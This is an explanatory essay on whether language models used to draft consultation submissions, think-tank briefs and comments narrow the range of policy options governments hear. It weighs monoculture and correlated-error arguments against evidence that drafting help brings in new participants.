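# Language models drafting policy advice and the risk of converging recommendations

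## How policy advice reaches governments and where language models enter

Governments take outside advice on many decisions. They hold public consultations, formally inviting comments on a question or proposal before they decide. They also appoint expert task forces, and their officials read briefs from think tanks, which are research organisations that try to influence policy. A submission is any text sent to a government by one of these routes. Some people and organisations now write submissions with large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that generate text by predicting how it is likely to continue. Researchers can only estimate how many do so. A few companies supply most of these models, so submissions from unconnected authors might come to resemble one another, and governments might hear fewer policy options. A policy option is a distinct course of action that a government could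 take, not a reason for it or a way of wording it.

### From the official draft to the decision

London's congestion charge, a daily fee for driving in the centre of the city, went through a typical consultation in 2025. Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, proposed in *Congestion Charge proposals* (2025) to raise the charge from £15 to £18, replace the full discount for electric vehicles with smaller ones, and restrict the 90% residents' discount to electric vehicles for new applicants. TfL compared this package with doing nothing, which it estimated would bring 2,200 more vehicles into the zone on an average weekday.

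Between 27 May and 11 August TfL received 4,561 responses, 99 of them from what it calls stakeholders. Several asked for measures that were not in the draft. London Living Streets, a walking campaign, backed the increase in its *TfL Congestion Charging consultation* (2025) but wanted it to match inflation since 2020, which would have meant a charge above £18. In the London Assembly's *Response to TfL consultation on Congestion Charge proposals* (2025), a member of the city's elected assembly suggested evening charging, a higher charge for the heaviest private vehicles, and scrappage schemes or interest-free loans to help small firms replace old vans. CoMoUK, a charity that represents shared transport, asked TfL to treat car-club vehicles differently from private cars. According to Air Quality News' *London Congestion Charge could cost car clubs £1m a year*, one club had put the cost of the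 higher charge and the smaller discount at about £878,000 over five years.

The Mayor considered the responses in October, and TfL announced the outcome in *Changes confirmed to the Congestion Charge to keep London moving sustainably* (2025). The £18 charge stood. Low-income and disabled residents on certain benefits got until March 2030 before their vehicles had to be electric, which TfL attributed to consultation feedback. Electric car-club vehicles that return to a fixed bay got a full discount, though TfL did not expressly attribute that change to the consultation. Moran (2025) reported in *Most EVs set to lose 100% London Congestion Charge exemption* that CoMoUK complained the discount covered only a handful of the clubs' electric cars. The measures did not include evening charging or a surcharge for heavy cars. The decision also lets the Mayor raise the charge in line with Tube fares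 in future without consultation.

The United States has a more formal version of this process, notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and must answer the significant ones. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments submitted to 44 federal agencies and used language models to link them to the rules. About 11% of the comments linked to modified provisions had wording that went directly into the new text, compared with 26% for added provisions. Human readers checked a sample of these labels and agreed with 80% of them.

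Think-tank briefs and task forces can come before an official draft exists, whereas most people who respond to a consultation are reacting to a draft. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the UK government, tells officials in *Consultation Principles 2018* (2018) to consult while a policy is still at a formative stage, and not to ask about issues on which they already have a final view. A think tank picks its own subject and timing, while the government usually picks a task force's members and question. Advice also passes from one route to another. The London assembly member took several of the suggestions above from an earlier report on road deaths.

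### What consultation is for

Officials often lack facts that outsiders hold, such as what a measure would cost a particular trade, and one good submission can supply them. Colson and Geeson (2017), in *Better consultations, better evidence*, interviewed 22 people for the UK medicines regulator, about half of them civil servants, and concluded that one response with new evidence may have more impact than a hundred objections without any. When officials need a missing fact, it matters a great deal that the person who holds it responds, and hardly at all whether the other responses are alike.

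Consultation also shows officials whom a policy would affect, and how. For this purpose, they need to hear from every affected group, and fifty more letters from a group they have already heard from add little. Different groups raise different concerns. In the American data of Spangher and colleagues, 63% of industry comments were mainly about economic costs and 67% of law firms' comments were about legal authority. Labour unions wrote most often about safety, and individuals wrote about a wide range of concerns. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, warns in *Regulating for people* against consulting only the "usual suspects", meaning interest groups with the resources to take part.

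The number of distinct options matters most when officials want alternatives, which stakeholders can help to identify (OECD, 2019). A British court case shows how easily a consultation can omit them. In 2012 the London borough of Haringey had to design its own scheme of council tax relief for poorer households, with less money from central government than before. Its consultation document proposed cutting relief for all working-age claimants by about a fifth. It did not mention the alternatives of raising council tax, cutting services or drawing on reserves. Haringey received 1,251 questionnaires and 36 letters and emails. At least ten responses suggested cutting services and at least eleven suggested a higher council tax, according to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014).

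These options were realistic, since about a quarter of English councils covered the whole shortfall without reducing relief and another third covered part of it. But Haringey's questionnaire asked which groups the council should protect, and the answers led it to exempt disabled people. The UK Supreme Court found for the claimant. According to its press summary, Lord Reed reasoned that meaningful participation required an outline of the realistic alternatives. The case predates ChatGPT, so a shortage of options in consultation responses is not by itself evidence that language models caused it.

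Consultation also serves legitimacy. UK Human Rights Blog's *Consultation duty gets to the Supreme Court* (2014) lists the purposes Lord Wilson gave for consultation in the same case: better decisions, sparing people a sense of injustice, and the democratic principle. The last two depend on people having a real chance to take part, and a thousand identical letters may still represent a thousand people who did. Many of the outsiders Colson and Geeson interviewed saw consultation as a matter of legitimacy. The civil servants mostly wanted evidence, and some departments read the standard text of a letter campaign once and then only count the copies.

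### How a language model produces a draft

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) explains to policymakers how a language model generates text. The software splits the user's request into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns them into lists of numbers. The model uses these numbers to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the draft is complete.

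The probabilities come from training, which begins with the model learning to predict words across billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet. Continuations common in that text become likely in the output, and what is absent from the text is largely absent from the output. For example, when a shopkeeper asks for a letter about a proposed congestion charge, the draft will probably mention lost trade, exemptions for small firms and better buses if most writing on the subject does. Because the software draws tokens at random, a second shopkeeper who makes the same request will get different sentences, but quite likely the same points.

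Some invented numbers show how drafting with a model could affect a rare idea. Suppose one person in fifty would think of charging cars by weight. If a hundred people write independently, the chance that nobody proposes it is 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 13%. Now suppose all hundred take their ideas from a model, and charging by weight appears in one draft in a thousand. The chance that nobody proposes it rises to 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 90%. The result depends on the two rates, however. If the idea appeared in one draft in ten, somebody would almost certainly propose it, and the model would have widened the range of proposals.

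Post-training, the later stage of model training, shapes answers towards what human or automated raters prefer. In a common method, raters compare several answers to the same request, and training then makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. Much of a model's usefulness for drafting comes from this stage, since a model that has only completed the first stage merely continues text. Post-training can also concentrate the output on fewer kinds of answer. If raters tend to prefer a courteous letter with practical amendments to a flat refusal, flat refusals become rare in the output, even where many people would have written one.

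Prompts can make drafts more alike, because people who respond to the same consultation often give the model the same official document. Spangher and colleagues suspect that the formal language of a proposed rule leads a model to write like lawyers and agency staff. In their test, 60% of the claims from GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, were procedural, compared with 16% of the claims in real comments. A claim is one specific point about a proposal, such as an objection, a reason or a requested change. They did not test whether the rule's formal language explains the difference. The newest model they tried, GPT-5, is now well behind the best models.

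### Four uses of a model

How much a language model shapes the advice a government receives depends on what people use the model for. Its effect on content is probably largest when they use it to find ideas. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from ChatGPT's early months, gives two sample requests for a comment supporting a proposed rule on fireworks. The first asks only for the comment, so the model has to supply every reason. The second includes a reason, that fireworks can be traumatic for small children and pets.

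A person who already has a position may ask for a first draft instead. The main request is the writer's own, but the model fills in the supporting claims, and the draft may shift the writer's view through anchoring, the tendency of a first suggestion to influence later judgment. Using a model to edit a finished text carries less risk because editing changes the wording and should leave the claims and options unchanged, provided the writer checks.

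Language models may influence the positions of organisations less than those of citizens writing alone, who have no internal process for agreeing a position first. The companies and trade associations that Colson and Geeson interviewed described drafting as a small task compared with consulting their own departments or members and agreeing a position. If they still work that way, a model that writes up the agreed position has little room to change it.

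Once submissions arrive, government staff summarise them. In the UK departments that Colson and Geeson studied, staff logged each response in two or three lines, and most of the officials in charge of a policy worked from the summary. Spangher and colleagues note that at least seven US federal agencies now report using AI tools to help analyse comments. If a summary omits an unusual option, anyone who reads only the summary will miss it, however varied the submissions were.

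In practice, writers combine these uses. Fourie and colleagues disclose that they used a model to collect and synthesise sources, critique their text, draft a table and edit the final version, but say the argument remained their own. They recommend fuller disclosure as a model contributes more to the substance of a text and not only its wording.

### Convergence in wording, in claims and in options

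Convergence means that submissions by different authors become more similar. Their wording, claims and policy options can each converge without the others.

A florist and a cycling club send letters with the same opening paragraph and the same polite offer to meet officials, but the florist wants the city to drop the charge and the club wants it doubled. Only their wording has converged. A hospital cleaner and a hotel manager both point out that the last bus leaves before late shifts end. The cleaner asks for an exemption for night workers and the manager asks for night buses, so officials receive two options based on the same claim.

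A retired teacher writes to the city about visiting her husband in a care home, and a plumbing firm sends a table of call-out costs. Their letters have no sentence or reason in common, but both writers ask the city to stop charging at six in the evening. If most of the city's post were like this, officials would see a wide variety of people and arguments but might never learn that they could charge by weight.

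Shared wording is the easiest kind of similarity to detect, but it may be the least informative. *Congestion Charge Proposals Consultation Response* (Polyviou, 2025), the business group BusinessLDN's submission to the London consultation, uses the phrase "Without the Congestion Charging scheme and the changes made since its introduction", which also opens a sentence on TfL's own consultation page. Templates are another old source of similarity, and both London Living Streets and the London Assembly member invited others to reuse their responses. A rise in similarity therefore implicates language models only if it exceeds what official drafts and templates already produced.

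Models can also hide convergence. US agencies have software that groups comments by similar text, and Brookings warned early on that a campaign could use a model to word one idea in many ways, making the comments harder for that software to group. Style is also a poor guide to content. When Spangher and colleagues compared model-written comments with real ones on the same proposals, 65–82% of the models' stylistic features and ways of framing an argument matched something a person had used, but only 18–30% of the models' claims did.

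People disagree about how drafting with language models affects the range of options governments hear. Some expect the range to shrink because many writers will draw on the same few tools. Others expect it to widen because drafting help will bring in people who would otherwise have sent nothing, along with problems and proposals new to officials. Some think drafting matters less than institutions, because officials choose what goes into the draft, whom they consult and which replies they act on.

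## The case that shared drafting tools narrow the options

Shared drafting tools could narrow the options even if the tools are good and the authors diligent. Suppose a small charity has one evening to answer a government consultation. A language model helps it write a clearer, better-reasoned letter than it could have written alone, and does the same for a local plumbing firm and a residents' association. All three are sensible to use the model. But the government wanted to learn what each of them knew and would have proposed separately. If their letters all start from one source, it learns less than it would expect to from three letters. The authors do not bear that loss, so they have little reason to prevent it.

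### Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model

The best-known formal version of this argument is about hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that the algorithm will fail everywhere at once, as a disease can destroy a crop with no genetic variety. The paper shows that monoculture can lower the quality of decisions even without such a failure, and even when the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

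In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A candidate is worth the same to either firm, but neither firm can observe that value. Each firm can use its own evaluator's ranking of the candidates or buy one from a vendor, who sells the same ranking to everybody. All the rankings contain random errors, though the vendor's contains fewer. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

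The firm that hires first wants the most accurate ranking, but the firm that hires second also has a reason to avoid its rival's list. If both use the vendor's ranking, the second firm gets the vendor's second choice, whereas with its own ranking it usually gets its own first choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan's first condition is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list is better on average than the second choice on that list. Under that condition, a firm whose rival uses the vendor would prefer its own ranking if it were as accurate as the vendor's.

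As the vendor's ranking improves, it reaches a level of accuracy at which a firm is indifferent between buying it and using its own. Just above that level, each firm will buy from the vendor whatever its rival does. At the point of indifference, a firm does exactly as well when both use the vendor as it would with its own ranking against a rival who uses the vendor. The second condition is that a firm does worse when the competitor who hires before it has a more accurate list, so a firm using its own ranking would do better if its rival did too. Both firms would therefore be better off if neither had bought.

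A small example makes this concrete. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the vendor's does so 60% of the time. Errors follow the Mallows model, a standard model in which a ranking becomes less probable with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. The expected value of the person a firm hires is then:

| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the vendor's |
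|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| Firm uses the vendor's | 1.282 | 1.239 |

The vendor's ranking is the better choice in both columns, so both firms buy it and get 1.239 each instead of 1.241. With two private rankings, the best candidate goes unhired 11.6% of the time. This rises to 12.4% with the shared ranking, because when the vendor wrongly ranks her last, there is no second ranking that might place her higher.

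The loss here is tiny, and it is small in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples too. They found a loss of about 4% with three candidates, and with three firms, each firm got about 0.551 instead of 0.552. Some patterns of error produce no loss, and if the vendor is much more accurate than the private evaluators, everyone gains from sharing.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a limit on the damage. (This is Robert Kleinberg; the earlier paper is by Jon.) In a more general version of the model, with any number of firms and sources of advice, firms acting in their own interest always achieve at least half of the best possible total, which the paper calls reassuring. The proof assumes that advice is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one, and if advice is badly biased, the loss has no limit. It also assumes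 that no candidate has negative value. Some policies do more harm than good, so the guarantee does not carry over to policy advice without further argument.

Consultations also differ from hiring because any number of authors can propose the same policy option, while only one firm can hire a given candidate. Two firms with the same list still end up with two different people, but a second proposal of the same option adds no new one. Authors have less reason than firms to avoid the shared source, because a duplicate proposal only loses them some attention. That loss can be real, though, since Colson and Geeson found that some departments merely count campaign letters.

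### How rare options disappear

An option needs only one author to reach the government, so the options most at risk are those few people would think of. Take again the idea of charging cars by weight, which one person in fifty would think of. At least one of 100 independent authors proposes it with probability 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%. Suppose that 70 of the authors rely on a model that never includes it. Only the other 30 might then propose it, and the probability falls to 1 − 0.98<sup>30</sup>, or about 45%. If there were fifty such ideas, officials would on average receive about 43 of them in the first case and 23 in the second.

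Popular options are unlikely to be lost. If one author in five would propose an option, at least one of the 30 independent authors will still raise it more than 99% of the time. Large consultations are also fairly unlikely to lose an option. In Haringey's council tax consultation, at least ten of nearly 1,300 responses suggested cutting services instead of relief. If exactly ten did, and 70% of the respondents had relied on a model that left the idea out, the expected number would have fallen to three, but the chance of at least one response mentioning it would still have been about 95%. An option is more likely to disappear from a consultation with a hundred responses, or from the evidence of a task force that reads thirty papers.

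In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) describes mode collapse, the tendency of generative models to produce the most common patterns in their training data too often and the others too rarely or not at all. He argues that this would happen even if the data represented the world perfectly. A model may therefore propose a rare idea less often than the people whose writing it learned from, or leave it out entirely.

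However, the fall to 45% also assumes that the 70 authors add nothing of their own, and that people with unusual ideas are as likely as anyone else to rely on a model. If half of the 70 still proposed whatever they would have thought of anyway, the option would appear about 73% of the time. The loss would also be smaller if people with unusual ideas mostly write without a model, and larger if they struggle to write and so depend on it most.

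### Independent judgement and its loss

Governments also use submissions to judge options they already know about, and for this they want advisers who do not all make the same mistake. The classic result is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) explains that the theorem assumes voters choose between two alternatives by majority, are equally competent, are each more likely to be right than wrong, and vote independently. Under these assumptions, the probability of a correct majority rises with every pair of voters added and approaches certainty as the group grows.

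If eleven independent voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Copies of one such voter always agree, so their majority is right 60% of the time no matter how many copies there are.

But voters who copy a better source can outperform independent voters. If the eleven copy a source that is right 80% of the time, their majority is also right 80% of the time. It would take seventeen independent voters, each right 60% of the time, to match that. Similarly, if a model knows more about a subject than most respondents do, and they adopt its view, the average submission improves and the majority view may too. Anyone who objects to convergence in that case has to show that the shared source is not much better than the people it replaces, or that something besides average accuracy matters.

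An official can get the answer of a source that is right 80% of the time by asking it once, so the value of a consultation often lies in judgement that does not come from that source. Adding ten independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, with every vote weighted by its reliability, would raise accuracy modestly, to about 83%. Adding ten copies of the source's answer would leave it at 80%. In Condorcet's model, voters also choose between two given options, so even perfectly accurate voting would not reveal a third.

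Most advisers fall somewhere between full independence and copying. Correlated error is the tendency of advisers who share a source to be wrong, or silent, about the same things, and a simple formula shows what it costs. Suppose *n* advisers each estimate a quantity, with error variance *v* and a correlation *r* between the errors of any two. The variance of their average is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent advisers has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of advisers:

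*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.2, a hundred advisers are worth about five independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is five. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies the same formula to majority votes. By its approximation, a hundred advisers who are each right 60% of the time would reach a correct majority about 98% of the time if they were independent, but only about 67% with *r* = 0.2.

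*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine language models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli checked their answers against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% expected from independent voters with the same individual error rates. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same developer than between models from different ones, so authors who use different developers' models may gain little independence. Using one model many times provides even less independence. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents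 running the same model forecast about as well as 1.4 independent forecasters.

These figures are for short questions with a right answer, so they don't estimate the effective number of consultation responses. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that any finding of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models. For example, two models that both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will often agree without influencing each other. Kohli allowed for difficulty and found that it explained only a small part of the shortfall. But people's errors were correlated too, and he estimated that a panel of ten people was worth between four and six independent voters.

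Even before language models, respondents were never fully independent. They read the same official document and the same newspapers, and many used templates. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that a shared body of evidence breaks Condorcet's assumption in arguably every courtroom and in many expert panels. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, find a fundamental tension between independence and competence. This tension arises because the facts and training that make people good judges are often the same for all of them. The effect of drafting tools therefore depends on how much they add to the existing correlation among respondents. If they raised it from 0.1 to 0.3, a hundred respondents would be equivalent to about three independent advisers instead of about nine.

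Officials may not notice the change, because correlated advisers look convincing. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the probability that a unanimous panel of independent advisers is right. For eleven advisers who are each right 60% of the time, it is about 99%. Eleven copies of one such adviser always agree, but they are still right only 60% of the time. Good independent advisers disagree more than one might expect. In a panel of twenty who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two members dissent in about 61% of cases. When nearly everyone consulted on a hard question agrees, officials should therefore ask where the answers came from.

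### Hong and Page's problem-solvers

People can vote only on alternatives that somebody has already found. As evidence that diversity helps people find them, its defenders often cite *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, which Hong and Page published in 2004. They claimed that a team chosen at random from a varied population of problem-solvers outperforms a team of the best individuals.

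Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, reproduced the computer simulation behind this claim. It uses a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random height between 1 and 100, where higher points represent better answers. Each problem-solver has three different step lengths between 1 and 12. It looks ahead by its first step length and moves if the point there is higher, then tries the second and the third, and repeats the cycle until none of them helps. Solvers work in groups of nine and take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck, until none can find a higher point. Over 1,000 random circles, groups of random solvers reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for groups of the nine best solvers, and did better than those groups 97.6% of the time.

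The best solvers lost because they were nearly the same. On one circle, all nine used the step lengths 4 and 12, so where one got stuck, the others mostly did too. Similarly, a hundred authors who start from the same competent draft each do well alone, but they all stop searching at the same point.

Hong and Page also offered a mathematical theorem, but Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, found a counterexample and argued that the corrected version is trivial. The corrected theorem assumes that no solver working alone always finds the best answer and that the whole pool working together always does. It concludes that a group containing the whole pool beats a group made up of copies of the pool's best member. Thompson objected that real employers do not choose among clones. That objection is weaker when the theorem is applied to drafting tools, because letters from one model can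 be much closer to copies than employees can.

Thompson also argued that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, not diversity, because the groups that scored highest on Hong and Page's own measure of diversity did worse than the typical random group. Grim and colleagues disagreed. They built groups that covered as many different step lengths as possible, and these groups beat the random ones, so the benefit came from having more step lengths to try.

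Grim and colleagues were just as critical of the broad lesson that others had drawn. On a purely random circle, a solver that does best on one problem has no advantage on the next, so the "best" solvers are just lucky. When Grim and colleagues made the circles smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar heights, skill carried over from one problem to another. Beyond a modest degree of smoothness, groups of the best solvers narrowly beat random groups. Random groups took the lead again when solvers could draw on a larger range of step lengths. *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that groups mixing experts with random solvers did particularly well when members searched at the same time instead of in turn.

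Other critics reject the simulations as a guide altogether. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when. The political theorist Landemore had used the Hong-Page result to defend democracy, arguing that including everyone is the easiest way to get diversity. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) replies that ability plays a crucial role in the theorem, and that a corrected version would support giving more power to the knowledgeable.

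The harm from shared drafts would depend on the shape of the policy problem. Setting the level of a congestion charge is probably a smooth problem, since £17 works much like £18, and one good adviser may get close to the best answer. Choosing between a daily fee, a charge by weight and a charge by distance looks less smooth, because improving one design does not lead to the others, so shared drafts would do more harm there. But nobody has measured the shape of real policy problems. Respondents to a consultation also do not build on one another's answers as the solvers do, so officials would have to combine the ideas themselves.

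### When models learn from model-drafted text

The narrowing could also get worse over time. Many submissions end up on public websites, where developers may collect them as training data. If a model leaves out a rare option, the next model's training data will contain fewer examples of it, and that model may leave it out more often. Some researchers fear that this will lead to knowledge collapse, in which people have access to an ever narrower set of ideas.

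How far this feedback loop suppresses an option depends on how many people still write their own submissions. Suppose that 2% of independent authors propose an option, that models draft 70% of new submissions, and that each round's models train on the previous round's submissions but include the option half as often. The share of submissions with the option falls from 2% to 1.3% in the first round and about 1.1% in the second, then settles at around 0.9% because independent authors keep proposing it. Without them, the share would halve every round until the option disappeared.

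*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) reports a related result for writing style. In the paper's model, each author's final style is a mixture of their preferred style, with weight 1 − λ, and the language model's style, with weight λ. If λ is the same for everyone, the difference between two authors is 1 − λ times the difference between their preferred styles, because the language model's style cancels out. A larger λ therefore brings authors closer together. Retraining the language model on what they write moves the style they converge on, but does not by itself reduce the differences between them. The paper also finds that authors may choose a larger λ than is good for the group, since each gains from a clear, conventional text and ignores the value of their distinctiveness to others. The paper models only style, and whether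 policy options behave the same way is an open question.

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 to write about 155 topics, split the answers into 70 million claims about the world and measured how varied the claims were. In most model families, newer models produced more varied claims than older ones, so the direct evidence so far does not show a collapse. A strong feedback loop would have had the opposite effect, though a weaker one could still exist, since developers changed many other things over those years. Every model's claims were less varied than those in the first 40 Google search results for the same topic, so a person who asks a model instead of searching may already start from a narrower set of ideas.

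## The case that drafting help lets more people be heard

Most people affected by a policy never write to officials about it. A hospital cleaner who knows that the last bus leaves before her shift ends may never tell the city, because a formal submission takes time, confidence and a command of official language. If a model helps her send one, officials learn something new, even if her letter sounds like everyone else's. The argument that shared tools narrow the options doesn't account for this gain, because it compares a letter written with a model to the one the same person would have written alone. On this view, the range of advice was already narrow before language models existed, partly because formal submissions are hard to write, and drafting help removes that obstacle.

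### Who was missing before

Revesz (2023), in *Broadening Public Participation and Community Engagement in the Regulatory Process*, set out these reasons for US agencies while he ran the White House office that reviews regulations. He cited a 2020 survey in which 5% of adults said they had contacted a federal agency in the past year. People with professional degrees were five times as likely to have done so as people who had not finished high school. Members of the public told his office that they did not know how to write an effective comment or what information would help. Official documents are also hard to read. In autumn 2021, agencies' statements of their regulatory priorities required an average of 19 years of schooling to understand. In addition, 26 million people in the United States speak English less than very well.

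A model can help with all of these problems. It does much less for people who have never heard of the proposal, lack internet access or distrust the government, and Revesz listed these barriers too.

Newcomers who do take part often write in a form that officials find hard to use. *Knowledge in the People* (Farina, Epstein and colleagues, 2012) reports on a website the team ran where the public could discuss live US proposals, including one to replace lorry drivers' handwritten logs with electronic recorders. Newcomers mostly told stories from their own lives, while officials and regular commenters expected data and step-by-step argument. The stories contained situated knowledge, the paper's term for facts about how a rule would work in a particular place or job.

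The courts reinforce that expectation. Holm and Goodwin (2025) write in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* that judges generally fault agencies only for ignoring technical arguments or arguments about competing interests, so officials have little incentive to look for anything else. They saw no obvious way to remove organised groups' technical advantage. A model that turns a driver's story into a formal argument might reduce that advantage.

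Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments on US policy about AI and excluded 10,452 as too short, because comments of that length seldom contain much substance. Individuals had written about 80% of the excluded comments. A busy official might well screen out short comments too.

### The public comment experiment

Arsenault and Kreps (2026), in *Whose voice counts?*, tested the access argument by asking participants to write a mock comment on a policy proposal. One group had help from a language model, and a control group worked unaided. Participants then reported how easy they found the writing and how well they understood the policy, and reviewers rated the comments' quality.

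At every education level, participants with the model found the writing easier, and reviewers rated their comments higher. The model did not improve participants' reported understanding of the policy, and Arsenault and Kreps write in their summary that education remained the strongest predictor of that understanding. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

No education group's comments improved more than the others', so the model did not close the gap in quality between them. Arsenault and Kreps argue that the gain may still matter most to less-educated people, because it could lift their comments over the threshold at which officials take them seriously. As a hypothetical example, suppose officials closely read only comments that score at least 5 out of 10. If the model's help adds two points to every score, a comment that would have scored 4 now gets a close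 reading, while one that would have scored 6 would have been read closely anyway.

Arsenault and Kreps also raise the possibility that people who already take part will use the models better. Data on consumer complaints give some reason to doubt that less-educated people will be slower to adopt them. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that models had written or substantially changed 19.9% of the complaint text from less-educated areas in the third quarter of 2024, compared with 17.4% from more-educated ones. However, the share was 10.9% outside highly urban areas, compared with 18.2% within them. These figures are averages for areas, so the people who used models in a less-educated area may have been the graduates who live there.

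### What the assisted letter replaces

Whether drafting help widens the range of views depends on what the writer would have sent without it, which could be nothing, a copy of a campaign letter, or an original letter.

In a hypothetical example, a city receives 100 original letters and a pile of identical campaign letters about its congestion charge. One resident in a hundred would think of asking for night buses, and the campaign letter does not mention them. The chance that at least one original letter asks for them is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63%. If 100 residents write with a model that never suggests night buses and drops the writer's own idea half the time, each letter has a 0.5% chance of asking for them.

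| What the 100 assisted letters replace | Chance that officials hear of night buses |
|---|---|
| No assisted letters | 63% |
| Silence | 78% |
| Copies of the campaign letter | 78% |
| The 100 original letters | 39% |

If all the original writers switched to the model, officials would need about 200 assisted letters to get back to 63%. If the model removed nine ideas in ten, they would need about 1,000. The range of ideas therefore widens only if enough new people write to more than make up for the ideas the model removes.

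But this calculation assumes that newcomers have the same ideas as the people who already write, and the access argument is strongest when their ideas differ. Suppose one night worker in ten would think of night buses and none of the usual writers would. Even if the model left out half of the night workers' ideas, twenty assisted letters from them would raise the chance that at least one letter mentions night buses from zero to 64%.

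Replacing campaign letters with comments drafted with a model's help loses little content. Prasad's *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?* reports that mass comments average 223 words, mostly express support or opposition, and rarely include facts or personal experience. But nothing is gained if supporters only ask a model to reword the campaign's text.

Arsenault and Kreps's experiment compared assisted letters with original ones. Because everyone in it wrote a comment, it could not show whether easier writing brings in people who would otherwise have stayed silent. The best evidence on that question comes from other kinds of writing.

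#### Lawsuits without lawyers

People who sue in a US federal court without a lawyer have to draft a formal complaint. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that, excluding prisoners' petitions, these plaintiffs brought 11.3% of civil cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.9% afterwards. Their quarterly filings rose from 4,152 to 6,423, while filings by lawyers fell by about 1,000. Even if all of those 1,000 cases had instead been filed without a lawyer, they would explain less than half of the rise, so many of the new plaintiffs probably would not otherwise have sued.

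Cohen-Sasson also flagged complaints whose vocabulary and sentence lengths resembled a model's. Of these, 79% came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the other complaints. But courts dismissed the flagged complaints more often, in 61% of finished cases compared with 54% for the others. The paper distinguishes access to drafting from effective access, and the new plaintiffs seem to have gained more access to drafting than effective access. They were not especially poor, since the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell.

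The study is observational, so it cannot show that models caused the rise. A comparison with prisoners, who probably have less access to models, makes it more plausible that they did. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, estimated that by the 2025 fiscal year self-representation had risen 6.6 percentage points more in other cases than in prisoners' petitions. All three work for a company that publishes its own AI benchmarks for legal work, but this estimate does not depend on those benchmarks.

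They also offer a simple model of the choice, in which a person with a claim can hire a lawyer, sue alone or do nothing. Suppose a lawyer costs $5,000 and wins 60% of the time, while suing alone takes $1,000 worth of effort and wins 20% of the time. Suing alone is then the best choice for claims worth between $5,000 and $10,000. If a language model halves the effort, the range becomes $2,500 to $11,250. People with claims worth $2,500 to $5,000 would then sue alone instead of doing nothing, and people with claims worth $10,000 to $11,250 would sue alone instead of hiring a lawyer.

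#### Petitions on Change.org

Zhang and colleagues expect this effect to be weaker where drafting is a small part of the work, which seems to be true of petitions on the website Change.org. In 2023 the site introduced a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Writers in the United States, Britain and Canada had full access eleven weeks before writers in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) uses the delay to measure the tool's effects on the petitions. It estimates that the tool generated more than half of the petitions in the countries that had it.

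The number of people writing petitions did not rise compared with a forecast from earlier trends. The median petition had been only 110 words long, so having to draft one had probably never stopped many people from petitioning. Drafting may also be a small barrier in a consultation with a short online questionnaire, but a formal comment on a long technical proposal is more like a lawsuit, which is harder to write.

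On Change.org, the tool raised the average similarity between petitions by 23% without adding any new writers. The similarity measure covers the whole text, so it does not distinguish convergence in wording from convergence in claims or options.

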